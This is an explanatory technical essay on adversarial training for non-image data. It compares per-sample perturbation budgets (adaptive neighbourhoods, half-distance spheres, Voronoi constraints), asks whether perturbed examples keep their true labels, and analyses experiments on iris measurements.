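# Per-sample perturbation budgets in adversarial training for non-image data, and whether the generated examples stay meaningful

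## Why a small change is assumed to keep the label

Adversarial training is a method of making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs, or loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will not. In 2013 researchers reported that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly by changing the picture too slightly for a person to see. Many defences followed. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes adversarial training as widely accepted to be the most effective of them in practice. The method produces such altered inputs during training and trains the network on them under their original labels.

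Most research on adversarial training has used images, where anyone can look at the altered version and confirm that a cat is still a cat. Researchers have since applied the method to flower measurements, loan records, network traffic and text, where checking by eye is hard or impossible. This work therefore relies heavily on the assumption that a small change leaves the correct label the same, which image research seldom had to defend.

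The true label of an input is its correct class, whatever the model outputs. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model misclassifies it even though its true label is unchanged. A cat repainted as a dog is not an adversarial example if the model answers "dog", because the true label has changed too. The model must also have classified the unaltered input correctly, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) specifies. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make to an input, measured by a stated distance. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget.

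### How an attack spends its budget

Let δ stand for the change, with one entry for each number in the input. Among the distances that Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, list, two come up constantly:

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

L2 is the straight-line distance between the original input and the changed one, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one number. Suppose a flower is described by four lengths. Adding 0.1 cm to all four is a change of 0.2 cm in L2 and 0.1 cm in L-infinity, while adding 0.2 cm to just one is a change of 0.2 cm in both. An L-infinity budget of ε therefore lets an attack change every number in the input at once, as long as none changes by more than ε.

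The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses that freedom in full. It starts from the loss L, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for every number in x, whether raising that number would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every number by exactly ε in the harmful direction:

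x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. Such a crude step works because the small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tried ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and their network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. After training on a mixture of clean and altered digits, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9% of altered digits.

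A single full-sized step can miss the worst point in the allowed region. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the source of the slower and more exact Carlini-Wagner attack, notes that FGSM's purpose was speed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α instead, and after each one it projects the result back into the allowed region:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )

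For an L-infinity budget, the projection Π takes any number that differs from its original value by more than ε and moves it back to the nearest permitted value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Without the projection, seven such steps could change a pixel by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

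They also gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form, a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the training program attacks each batch of inputs using the current model (the inner maximum), then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered batch (the outer minimum). On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 87.3% accuracy on clean inputs, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training, and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack.

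### The premise

The label y in that formula never changes, so training treats x + δ as a member of the class of x, whatever δ the attack finds. Goodfellow and colleagues likened the procedure to requesting labels for new points, except that "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human labeler.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the premise an exact form. They posit an oracle O that returns the true label of any input, and they point out that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes

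O(x + δ) = O(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The assumption is that every point within ε of a training input has that input's label. Some papers state this as a separate requirement. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), on medical scans, requires both that the alteration be small and that it leave the content of the scan unchanged. Others treat it as a consequence of smallness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the changes as so limited that they mostly carry no meaning. Huang and colleagues do both. Their formal definition includes a human judge, but their traffic-light example replaces the judge with a rule that two inputs a very small distance apart are the same. This replacement is understandable, because a training run generates far more altered inputs than anyone could pay people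 to inspect.

For images at the usual budget, it is reasonable to assume that a small change keeps the label. Most of the CIFAR-10 results that Bai and colleagues tabulate use ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value move by about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image discards them. Their argument does not cover 8/255, which is eight times that limit. The larger budget is justified by people looking at the pictures and seeing no difference that matters.

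*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) also provides some support for the premise. Across four image datasets, excluding a handful of noisy examples, images of different classes are three to seven times the usual attack radius apart, so the regions around two such images do not overlap. This support is weaker than it may appear, because the measurement covers only the images in those datasets, while the premise covers every image that could be constructed within ε.

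None of these reasons carries over neatly to other data. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that FGSM applies the same ε to every feature. This works for pixels because they share a unit and a range, but the columns of a loan record do not. Rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1 gives them a common range but not a common meaning. If loan terms run from 12 to 72 months and amounts from 1,000 to 100,000 euros, the image budget of 8/255 permits a change of almost two months in the term and about 3,100 euros in the amount. A person can't tell by looking at the row whether that change turns an applicant who would repay into one who would not.

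Petal length is measured to a known precision, so a botanist with a ruler marked in millimetres could defend a budget of about a millimetre. Larger budgets are harder to justify, because a change of half a centimetre may mean nothing for a flower unlike any other species but may move another flower into a different species' range. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) faced this difficulty when it used a well-known table of iris measurements to compare the usual measure of adversarial robustness with the probability that a prediction survives natural variation. The study had to assume how large the natural variation was, and how well the two measures agreed depended on that assumption.

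For text, it is unclear what counts as a small change. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) lists how text differs from images: text is discrete, readers notice a changed word or letter, and a minimal edit can reverse the meaning. Deleting one "not" can flip the sentiment of a sentence, while changing one pixel does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of another animal. An attack can instead make small changes to a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word in the model, but the resulting vector may not correspond to any word.

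### Wrong class, or no possible input

An altered input can be invalid because it now belongs to another class, as when a flower ends up with the measurements of a different species. It can also be impossible, such as a petal of negative length or a loan whose monthly payment contradicts its amount and term. A valid adversarial example could occur in its domain, and its true label is unchanged. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes both conditions in its definition, and excludes anything outside the input domain on the grounds that a classifier is not required to label it.

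Tramèr and colleagues use a related "garbage class" for inputs that people could not label at all. It corresponds only loosely to impossible inputs, since a loan officer might well judge an application whose figures contradict each other. Images easily meet the requirement that an input be possible. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how attack software clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 255, and any grid of such values is at least a picture.

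When a perturbation moves an input into another class, the input keeps its original label, which is now wrong, and training penalizes the model for predicting the correct class. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that such mismatches between assigned and true labels are inherent to adversarial training, and that they can explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new inputs falls late in training.

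Impossible inputs do a different kind of harm, because training on them can use up the model's capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than ordinary classification does, and that small networks trained against a PGD attack sometimes learned only to predict one fixed class. Their experiments used images, but if resistance takes that much capacity on other data too, training a model to resist impossible inputs leaves less capacity for the inputs it will actually receive.

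Robustness scores also become less accurate. If an altered input from class A has become a member of class B and the model predicts B, the test counts this correct prediction as a successful attack because it compares the prediction with the old label. If the model still predicts A, the test counts the mistake as robustness. An impossible input may have no correct label, and a failure recorded on it could never happen in use.

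Even in photographs, a small change does not always keep the label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.71% and then showed people the altered images that its best model still got wrong. People also misclassified many of these images, which the paper calls invalid. Part of the gap between that model and a perfect score therefore comes from invalid images produced by the attack, rather than from a weakness in the model.

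### Digits that change class within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues went looking for violations of the premise on purpose. An ordinary attack searches for a change that moves the model's answer and leaves the true label alone. They searched for small changes that move the true label and leave the model's answer alone, and called the results invariance-based adversarial examples. (By the definition used here these are not adversarial examples at all, since the correct answer has changed.)

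Their automatic procedure started with an MNIST test digit, then rotated (by up to 20 degrees), shifted, sheared and resized the training images of other digits. It picked a near match from these and moved the original towards it. One version limited how far each pixel could move, to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other reduced the number of changed pixels (known as L0) by discarding every patch of change not needed to form the new digit. Each automatic attack contributed 100 images, and one of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

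Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which had not been altered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the same new digit.

| Alteration | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

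The readers were reliable, as all of them agreed on 98 of 100 untouched digits and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The successful few-pixel attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a forerunner of this work, also used a panel of 40.

These budgets were ordinary. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at 0.3, and Goodfellow and colleagues had defended 0.25 by arguing that each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. People can read digits altered by the speckle that FGSM produces, but the premise that a small change keeps the label covers every change of that size, including one designed to fool a human reader.

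Defended models did badly on the relabelled digits. A network trained with PGD at 0.3 scored 92% robust accuracy on the standard test at that budget, but it agreed with the readers on none of the digits that had changed class within the same budget. An undefended network agreed on 33%. The set is small because the automatic attack at 0.3 changed the readers' label on only 21 of 100 images. However, the pattern held across the other defences and at 0.4.

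One defence has a proof that, for 87% of test digits, its answer still matches the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic images at that budget, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the readers only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but the original label is no longer correct for many of these images.

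The problem had not shown up on ordinary test data because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so a test set contains hardly any of the in-between shapes that the attack constructs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports reassuringly large distances between classes, but it measures them between dataset examples, so they also fail to account for these shapes.

It is less certain how far this applies to photographs. The MNIST budgets are about ten times 8/255, the usual budget for photographs. For natural images, Tramèr and colleagues rely on other people's results, which show that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, one of 25/255 reliably misleads people on CIFAR-10, and one of 32/255 can blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. These changes are two to four times the usual budget, so 8/255 still seems a fairly good rule for most photographs, though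 with a smaller margin than its routine use suggests.

A change to input x keeps its label if it is smaller than ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that moves x into another class. This size differs from input to input. A single ε that exceeds ε*(x) for some inputs gives them wrong labels in training, while one small enough to be safe for all inputs leaves most with less protection than they could have. Adaptive neighbourhoods, which give each training point its own radius, are meant to match ε*(x) more closely.

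ε*(x) can only be estimated, because its definition depends on the true labels of inputs that nobody has labelled. Even if the exact value were known, a sphere of that radius around x would leave out some inputs that belong to the same class but lie farther away. A distance that always placed members of the same class nearer than members of any other would avoid this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

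## Computing a separate radius for each data point

Nobody can compute ε*(x), but a training set provides some evidence about it. If the most similar flower of another species lies 0.4 cm from flower x, and both labels are right, then ε*(x) cannot exceed 0.4 cm, because a change of that size turns one flower into the other. It is harder to show that ε*(x) is large. If no flower of another species lies within 2 cm of x, ε*(x) may be large, or closer flowers of another species may exist that botanists haven't measured.

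In *Adaptive Neighbourhoods for the Discovery of Adversarial Examples*, Morgan, Paiement and colleagues (2021) proposed giving each training point its own perturbation budget, ε_i. This budget is the radius of an adaptive neighbourhood, a sphere around the point. The radius depends on how close the other classes are and how densely the data cover that part of the space. Existing attacks such as FGSM and PGD can use it by replacing ε with ε_i. They expected the attacks to be better suited to non-image data, and hoped that adversarial training could use larger regions "without creating incorrect labels".

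The method assumes that the boundary between classes may run close to a training point, so that even a small perturbation can cross it. It also assumes that sparse data make boundaries look simpler than they are. With five points from each class, a straight line with a wide gap on either side will often separate them, but with five hundred, one class might turn out to extend deep into that gap. A wide gap is therefore better evidence that points can be perturbed without crossing the boundary when the data are dense than when they are sparse.

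Some researchers have deliberately searched sparse regions, reasoning that a model is most likely to fail where it had little training data. That is reasonable, but people also know least about the true labels in those regions, so an apparent failure may not be a real one. Adaptive neighbourhoods are meant to limit how far the search extends from points in sparse regions.

### Measuring density

The method measures how crowded a point's surroundings are with an inverse-multiquadric function, which converts a distance r into a number between 0 and 1:

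φ(r) = 1 / √(1 + (γr)²)

At distance 0 the value is 1, and it falls as the distance grows. The parameter γ sets how fast: at r = 1/γ the value is about 0.71, and at r = 10/γ about 0.10. The density at a training point x is the sum of these values over all training points of the same class:

ρ(x) = Σ φ(‖x − x_j‖), over every x_j in the class of x

The sum includes x itself, so ρ is at least 1, and a completely isolated point has a density of almost exactly 1.

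φ falls slowly by design, so distant points still add to a point's density. At r = 10/γ, a bell curve is practically zero, but φ still gives a point a tenth of the weight of a near one. Suppose an unusual bank customer is at that distance from 1,000 others of the same class. The customer's density is about 100, although nobody similar is in the data. By comparison, twenty nearly identical customers in a rare class have a density of at most 20 each. The measure therefore mixes local crowding with class size, which matters for data such as fraud records, where one class may far outnumber the other.

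### The largest spheres that do not overlap

Stated as an optimisation problem, the method looks for the largest possible spheres under two constraints. Spheres of different classes must not overlap, and the volume of each sphere must be a linear function of the density at its centre. Leaving out a constant factor, a sphere of radius ε_i in D dimensions has volume ε_i^D, so the constraints are

ε_i + ε_j ≤ d(x_i, x_j), whenever x_i and x_j belong to different classes

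ε_i^D = α·ρ(x_i) − β

where d is the Euclidean (L2) distance and α and β are constants. The printed version of the overlap constraint takes the absolute value of d(x_i, x_j) − (ε_i + ε_j) and then the smaller of that and zero. Read literally, this is always zero and rules nothing out, so the bars must be a slip; without them the expression is negative exactly when two spheres overlap.

The density constraint has less effect on the radius than on the volume. With four features and β = 0, doubling the density doubles the volume but increases the radius by only 19%. With a thousand features, the radius would hardly change.

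The formulation also leaves open how to divide the space between two neighbours, because it lists the volumes to be maximised without combining them into a single score. Maximising their sum, the obvious choice, would give nearly all the space to one point and leave the other almost unprotected. For two points of different classes, 1 cm apart in four dimensions, equal radii of 0.5 cm give a total volume of 0.125, ignoring a constant factor, while radii of 0.9 cm and 0.1 cm give 0.656.

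In any case, two points that lie close together cannot both reach the volume that their density prescribes without overlapping. The method therefore gives up on an exact solution and uses an algorithm that grows all the spheres gradually:

1. Set a stopping threshold of 10⁻²⁰, and set the round counter n to 1.
2. Give every training point a radius of 0 and mark it as growing.
3. Take each growing point x_i in turn and compare it with every point x_j of another class. If d(x_i, x_j) ≤ ε_i + ε_j, the two spheres touch, and x_i stops growing for good.
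4. If x_i has not stopped, compute its next increment, exp(−ρ(x_i)·n).
5. If the increment is at or below the threshold, x_i stops. Otherwise, add the increment to ε_i.
6. Once every growing point has had its turn, raise n by 1 and return to step 3. Finish when no point is growing.

Older classification algorithms also grew a region around each data point until it met a region of another class. The new element is an increment that shrinks each round at a rate that depends on the density. Because ρ is at least 1, no region can grow for more than 46 rounds.

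### A formula that favours isolated points

The explanation that accompanies the algorithm is that spheres in areas of low density grow more slowly and end up small. The printed increment has the opposite effect. If a sphere never meets another, its radius is the sum of a geometric series:

exp(−ρ) + exp(−2ρ) + exp(−3ρ) + … = 1 / (exp(ρ) − 1)

This total falls as the density ρ rises. A point's radius is 0.582 at a density of 1, 0.157 at a density of 2, and 0.019 at a density of 4.

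In a small example with neighbouring classes, class A has points at 0 and 0.2 on a line, class B has one point at 1, and γ = 1. Each A point contributes 1 to its own density and 1/√1.04 ≈ 0.98 to the other's, so both have a density of about 1.98. The B point has a density of 1. In the first three rounds, the A spheres grow by 0.138, 0.019 and 0.003, and the B sphere grows by 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. The radii approach 0.160 for A and 0.582 for B. Their sum, 0.742, is less than the distance of 0.8 between B and the nearest A point, so the A and B spheres never touch and the overlap check does not affect the result.

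B's sphere extends down to 0.418, well past the midpoint of 0.6 between the classes. B gets the largest budget even though the data contain the least information about its surroundings, and a perturbed version of it can end up nearer to A while still carrying the label B.

For larger classes, the printed rule gives radii close to zero. In a class of 50 points that all lie within 1/γ of one another, every density is above 35 and every radius is below 10⁻¹⁵. The iris data have 50 flowers per species, yet a plot of their adaptive neighbourhoods shows circles large enough to intersect. Whoever produced the plot must have used either a large γ, so that each flower had few neighbours within 1/γ, or a different increment.

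Dividing by the density instead of multiplying, so that the increment is exp(−n/ρ), would make the formula match the explanation. The increments would then sum to 1/(exp(1/ρ) − 1), which is close to ρ − ½ for larger densities and so rises almost linearly with density. In the example, unobstructed growth would give the A points a radius of 1.52 and the B point a radius of 0.58. This repair is a guess, though it fits both the explanation and the density constraint. Deleting the minus sign would not repair the formula, because the increments would grow without limit and the first step from either A point would be 7.2, far beyond B.

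It also needs a smaller first step. With exp(−n/ρ), the first round brings the radius to 0.60 for the A points and 0.37 for the B point, so the spheres overlap before the algorithm next checks.

The authors have released the method as a Python package. According to its PyPI page, *Adaptive Neighbourhoods for the Discovery of Adversarial Examples*, a user passes the data and class labels to a function called epsilon_expand, which returns the neighbourhoods. The package's documentation page, *API*, describes an initial step size that the printed algorithm lacks. It is 10⁻⁷ by default and should be small enough to avoid points of other classes "before being modulated by the density information". This would fix the oversized first step. But if the package only multiplied the printed increment by this step size, no radius could exceed 0.00000006, which is too small to be useful. Its growth rule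 therefore probably differs from the printed one in other ways too.

The printed method clearly contains the contradiction, but nothing here proves that the software does too. It may be a mistake in the write-up. If the experiments did use the printed increment, their budgets were largest where the data were sparsest. A user can check a given version of the package by running the three points above and comparing the radii. If the isolated point gets a larger sphere, the code has the same problem.

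### Half the distance to the nearest other class

A simpler rule avoids the sign question because it leaves density out. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, find the distance g_i from each training point to the nearest training point with a different label, and set

ε_i = c · g_i

for some constant c. If c is at most ½, spheres of different classes cannot overlap. The distance between two points of different classes is at least as large as g_i and at least as large as g_j, so the radii together come to at most ½(g_i + g_j) ≤ d(x_i, x_j). In the three-point example with c = ½, the A points get 0.5 and 0.4 and the B point gets 0.4. No sphere passes the midpoint, and the result does not depend on the order in which a program visits the points.

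Chowdhury and Urner also argue for separate radii with an example. In their example, the data lie at only four points in a plane, with (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) in one class and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) in the other. The left-hand pair is 0.2 apart, so a single radius for all the data can be at most 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 meets that requirement, but it passes within 0.1 of (1, 0.9), which could have had a margin of 0.55. Training with a shared budget does not favor a boundary with the larger margin.

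A shared budget that is too large does more damage. They prove that, for some data with cleanly separated classes, raising the radius slightly above the safe value makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

Their main theorem addresses whether the enlarged training set still leads to the right answer. They replace each training point with random points from its sphere, all with the original label, and apply the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training point. With c = ½ and enough data, the error of this rule falls below any chosen level. However, the amount of data required grows very fast with the number of features. For four features scaled from 0 to 1, with a tenth of the inputs within 0.1 of the boundary, the theorem guarantees an error below 10% with 90% confidence only when there are more than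 a billion training points. Far fewer may be enough in practice. The theorem shows that the spheres do no harm with enough data, but it doesn't show that 150 flowers are enough to set them well.

It also assumes that the features determine the label. That may be nearly true of flowers, but two loan applicants with identical records can differ in whether they repay. The distance between them is zero, so they and every other applicant with the same record get a budget of zero. Chowdhury and Urner conjecture that other learning methods behave like the nearest-neighbour rule under these conditions, but prove the result only for that rule.

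### What a sphere around a training point can miss

Both rules keep spheres away from labelled points, but the true class boundary may lie elsewhere. Suppose that class A in the three-point example ends at 0.3. The half-distance rule lets the A point at 0.2 move as far as 0.6, and the much smaller printed radius still lets it reach 0.36. Under either rule, examples generated beyond 0.3 would have the wrong label. The density limit is meant to reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because a region with many points of one class may still contain an unsampled pocket of another.

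The growing algorithm does not fully guarantee even that spheres avoid each other, because it checks for contact before each step and never reverses a step. With γ = 10 in the example, the density at the A points falls to 1.45 and their spheres grow further. After two rounds, the nearer A point and B have radii of 0.291 and 0.503, which add up to just under 0.8. In the third round, the A point's sphere grows again, the check for B then detects the contact, and both spheres stop with an overlap of 0.007.

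That is harmless, but steps early in the process can be much larger. For example, if two points of different classes are 0.3 apart and both have a density of 1, the radius of whichever comes first in the data file grows to 0.368 in its first step. This covers the other point, whose radius then stays at zero. Setting each radius to half the distance between the points would have given both 0.15. A small initial step, such as the one the package uses, largely fixes this, as would a final pass that shrinks the radii of any overlapping pair.

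The printed rule also depends on the units of measurement, because it caps every radius at 0.582 whatever the unit. If someone records the three-point example in millimetres instead of centimetres without changing γ, B's radius shrinks from 0.582 cm to 0.582 mm, and the radii at the A points shrink about fivefold. The half-distance rule gives the same spheres in either unit.

Neither rule solves the problem of features in different units, which also affects a fixed budget. In a loan table, amounts in euros dominate every distance, and a sphere with a radius of 50 allows either a trivial change of 50 euros or a drastic change of 50 months. Rescaling the columns changes the spheres but does not make a month comparable to a euro.

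Euclidean distance also loses contrast as the number of features grows. Two inputs with four independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, are typically about 0.8 apart, give or take a quarter. With 10,000 such features, the typical distance is about 41 and the spread is still about a quarter, so all points are almost equally far apart. The density sum is then roughly a constant times the number of points in the class. Real measurements are rarely independent, and researchers commonly assume that they lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the data have columns, which would preserve some contrast. Before relying on ρ for high-dimensional data, it is worth checking how much contrast remains, for example by comparing the densities of known typical points with those of known unusual ones.

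A single wrong label can sharply shrink the spheres around nearby points in a dense region. If someone records a third flower at 0.1 as class B by mistake, the half-distance rule cuts the budget at 0 from 0.5 to 0.05 and the budget at 0.2 from 0.4 to 0.05. The mislabelled flower also gets its own sphere, and training teaches the model the wrong class throughout it. Ignoring labels that contradict all their neighbours would prevent this, but it would also ignore rare flowers that really are exceptions.

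### Voronoi cells

A sphere has the same radius in every direction, so the nearest point of another class limits movement away from that point as much as movement towards it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, dropped the sphere. In their method the attack may move x anywhere within its Voronoi cell, the set of all points that are closer to x than to any other training point:

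Vor(x) = { x′ : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ for every other training point z }

In practice they leave out training points of the same class, since moving towards them does no harm, and check only the ten nearest points of each other class. MNIST has ten classes, so this takes 90 comparisons per image instead of almost 60,000. The attack takes gradient steps from x and stops before any step that would bring the example closer to one of those points than to x. Unlike the growing spheres, it therefore cannot overshoot the points it checks.

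In the three-point example the methods permit the following movements:

| Training point | Printed adaptive radius (γ = 1) | Half-distance sphere | Voronoi constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | −0.16 to 0.16 | −0.5 to 0.5 | anything up to 0.5 |
| A at 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.36 | −0.2 to 0.6 | anything up to 0.6 |
| B at 1 | 0.42 to 1.58 | 0.6 to 1.4 | anything from 0.6 up |

The Voronoi constraint and the half-distance sphere let a point move equally far towards the other class, but only the sphere limits how far it can move away. The difference grows with more features, because the Voronoi constraint also lets the point move any distance sideways, parallel to the boundary.

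Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that this freedom matters because spheres around training points cover so little. Suppose the real data lie on a k-dimensional surface inside a d-dimensional space, and a classifier should be right everywhere within ε of that surface. They prove that, for a fixed number of training points, the share of this region inside the spheres shrinks towards zero as d − k grows, so a classifier that is right inside every sphere may still be wrong in almost all of the region. In one of their test sets, two parallel planes with training points on a square grid, the spheres can cover at most about 30% of the region when d − k is 10, and less than 1% when it is 500.

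Training on Voronoi cells helped on these planes, though less than those percentages might suggest. Each model's score was its robust accuracy averaged over a range of budgets, with 1 as a perfect result. The Voronoi model scored 0.99 with 10 extra dimensions and 0.92 with 500, compared with 0.94 and 0.87 for the sphere-trained model. The sphere-trained model had evidently generalized a good deal beyond the regions its spheres covered.

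On MNIST the difference was larger. Mądry and colleagues trained their model with a budget of 0.3, and up to that budget it did about as well as the Voronoi model. At 0.4 its accuracy was 2.6%, compared with 76.3% for the Voronoi model. Part of that gap arises because 0.4 exceeds the budget it was trained with. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell retrained it at 0.4, its average score rose from 0.67 to 0.76, still below the Voronoi model's 0.81. On CIFAR-10 both methods scored 0.29, but the Voronoi model had somewhat lower clean accuracy and did better under larger perturbations. All these figures come from FGSM and one iterative version of it, so stronger attacks could lower them.

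The result at 0.4 is also hard to interpret, because people saw a different digit in many of the images that Tramèr and colleagues altered within that budget. FGSM's speckle usually leaves a digit readable, so the 76.3% may be mostly genuine. But the Voronoi constraint still allows changes that turn one digit into another, because it only requires that no stored image of another digit be closer to the altered image than the original is.

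Training on Voronoi cells in effect trains a network to reproduce the nearest-neighbour rule. That rule works well where data are dense. Where data are sparse, the cells are larger and the rule's boundary runs halfway between whatever points happened to be collected. Morgan and colleagues advise caution in this situation.

In tabular data, an unbounded cell also allows impossible inputs. For example, a perturbation can give a flower at the edge of the data a petal two metres long and still leave it closer to its original training point than to any point from another species.

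*Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) closes the open side by adding a distance limit, ε. Its adversarial examples must be closer to x than to any other data point and also within ε of x. The limit reduces the computation needed, because any input within ε of x is automatically closer to x than to points more than 2ε away, so those points can be ignored. On flower or loan data, the combination would rule out extreme values such as the two-metre petal. However, ε would again have to be chosen, and the positions of the training points give little indication of how far an input can safely move into empty space.

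## Experiments with adaptive neighbourhoods on flower measurements and solar radio data

*Adaptive Neighbourhoods for the Discovery of Adversarial Examples* sets out the theory of the method, and its first author published the experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Strategies to use Prior Knowledge to Improve the Performance of Deep Learning* (Morgan, 2022). Morgan used the adaptive radii both to attack trained models and to generate examples for adversarial training. One experiment used iris measurements and the other recordings of solar radio bursts. The recordings are images, so only the iris experiment tests the claim that the method suits non-image data.

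### Iris measurements

The iris table gives the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. Morgan trained a network with one hidden layer of ten units to predict the species. He repeated the training ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the flowers for testing.

The fixed-budget attacks were FGSM and PGD, both with ε = 0.1, and PGD took 100 steps of 2/255. Morgan chose 0.1 because some data points lie close together. The adaptive versions replaced 0.1 with each flower's own radius ε_i.

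Morgan reports the F1 score averaged over the three species. For each species, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flowers assigned to the species that belong to it, and recall R is the share of the species' flowers that the network classifies correctly. F1 is high only when both are high. Because the species are equally common, the average stays close to accuracy, and a drop of 0.01 means about 1.5 more errors among the 150 flowers.

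| Training | No attack | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 0.1 | FGSM, adaptive | PGD, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9745 | 0.9278 | 0.8572 | 0.7764 | 0.8461 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 0.9811 | 0.9408 | 0.8468 | 0.7873 | 0.8448 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 0.9867 | 0.9462 | 0.8680 | 0.8508 | 0.8759 |
| Random, adaptive | 0.9936 | 0.9272 | 0.8274 | 0.7935 | 0.8454 |
| FGSM, adaptive | 0.9936 | 0.9406 | 0.8420 | 0.8140 | 0.8588 |
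| PGD, adaptive | 0.9936 | 0.9472 | 0.9472 | 0.8679 | 0.8753 |

"Random" training moved each flower by a random amount within its sphere, without using the model's gradient.

Adaptive radii made FGSM much stronger against the ordinary network. The score fell to 0.7764 instead of 0.9278, a difference of about 23 flowers. The standard deviations across the ten folds were 0.0813 and 0.0618, so the gap is roughly twice the spread between folds and nearly five times the standard error of the difference between the two averages. The standard error calculation assumes independent folds, and these are not quite independent because their training sets overlap. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation.

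For PGD the gap was 0.0111, or fewer than two flowers, which chance could easily produce given standard deviations of 0.1036 and 0.0968. Adaptive PGD was weaker than fixed PGD against three of the other networks (those trained with fixed PGD, random changes and adaptive FGSM). Morgan concluded that adaptive radii help both attacks, FGSM more than PGD, but the table supports this only for FGSM.

### A better budget or just a larger one

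Morgan attributes the stronger attacks to some radii exceeding 0.1, which lets the attack move those flowers closer to the estimated boundary between species. That is very likely right, but it makes the result hard to interpret, because attacks generally get stronger with larger budgets. The tables include no run in which the fixed ε equals the average adaptive radius, so readers can't tell whether the attacks are stronger because the budget suits each flower better or because it is simply larger.

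The drop is at least large enough to show that the experiment did not use the near-zero radii that the printed growth rule can give for crowded classes.

FGSM may also have enlarged the budget by moving samples outside their spheres. The adaptive radii are L2 distances, while FGSM's ε is an L-infinity limit, so changing all four measurements by ε_i moves a flower 2ε_i, twice the radius of its sphere. To stay inside, FGSM would have to change each measurement by only ε_i/2. Morgan describes replacing the attack's ε with the learnt radius and mentions no rescaling in the account of the experiments. The released software doesn't show whether the radii were rescaled, because the function in the Adaptive Neighbourhoods documentation only computes them and leaves the attack to the user. Passing these radii unchanged to a standard FGSM program makes the steps too long.

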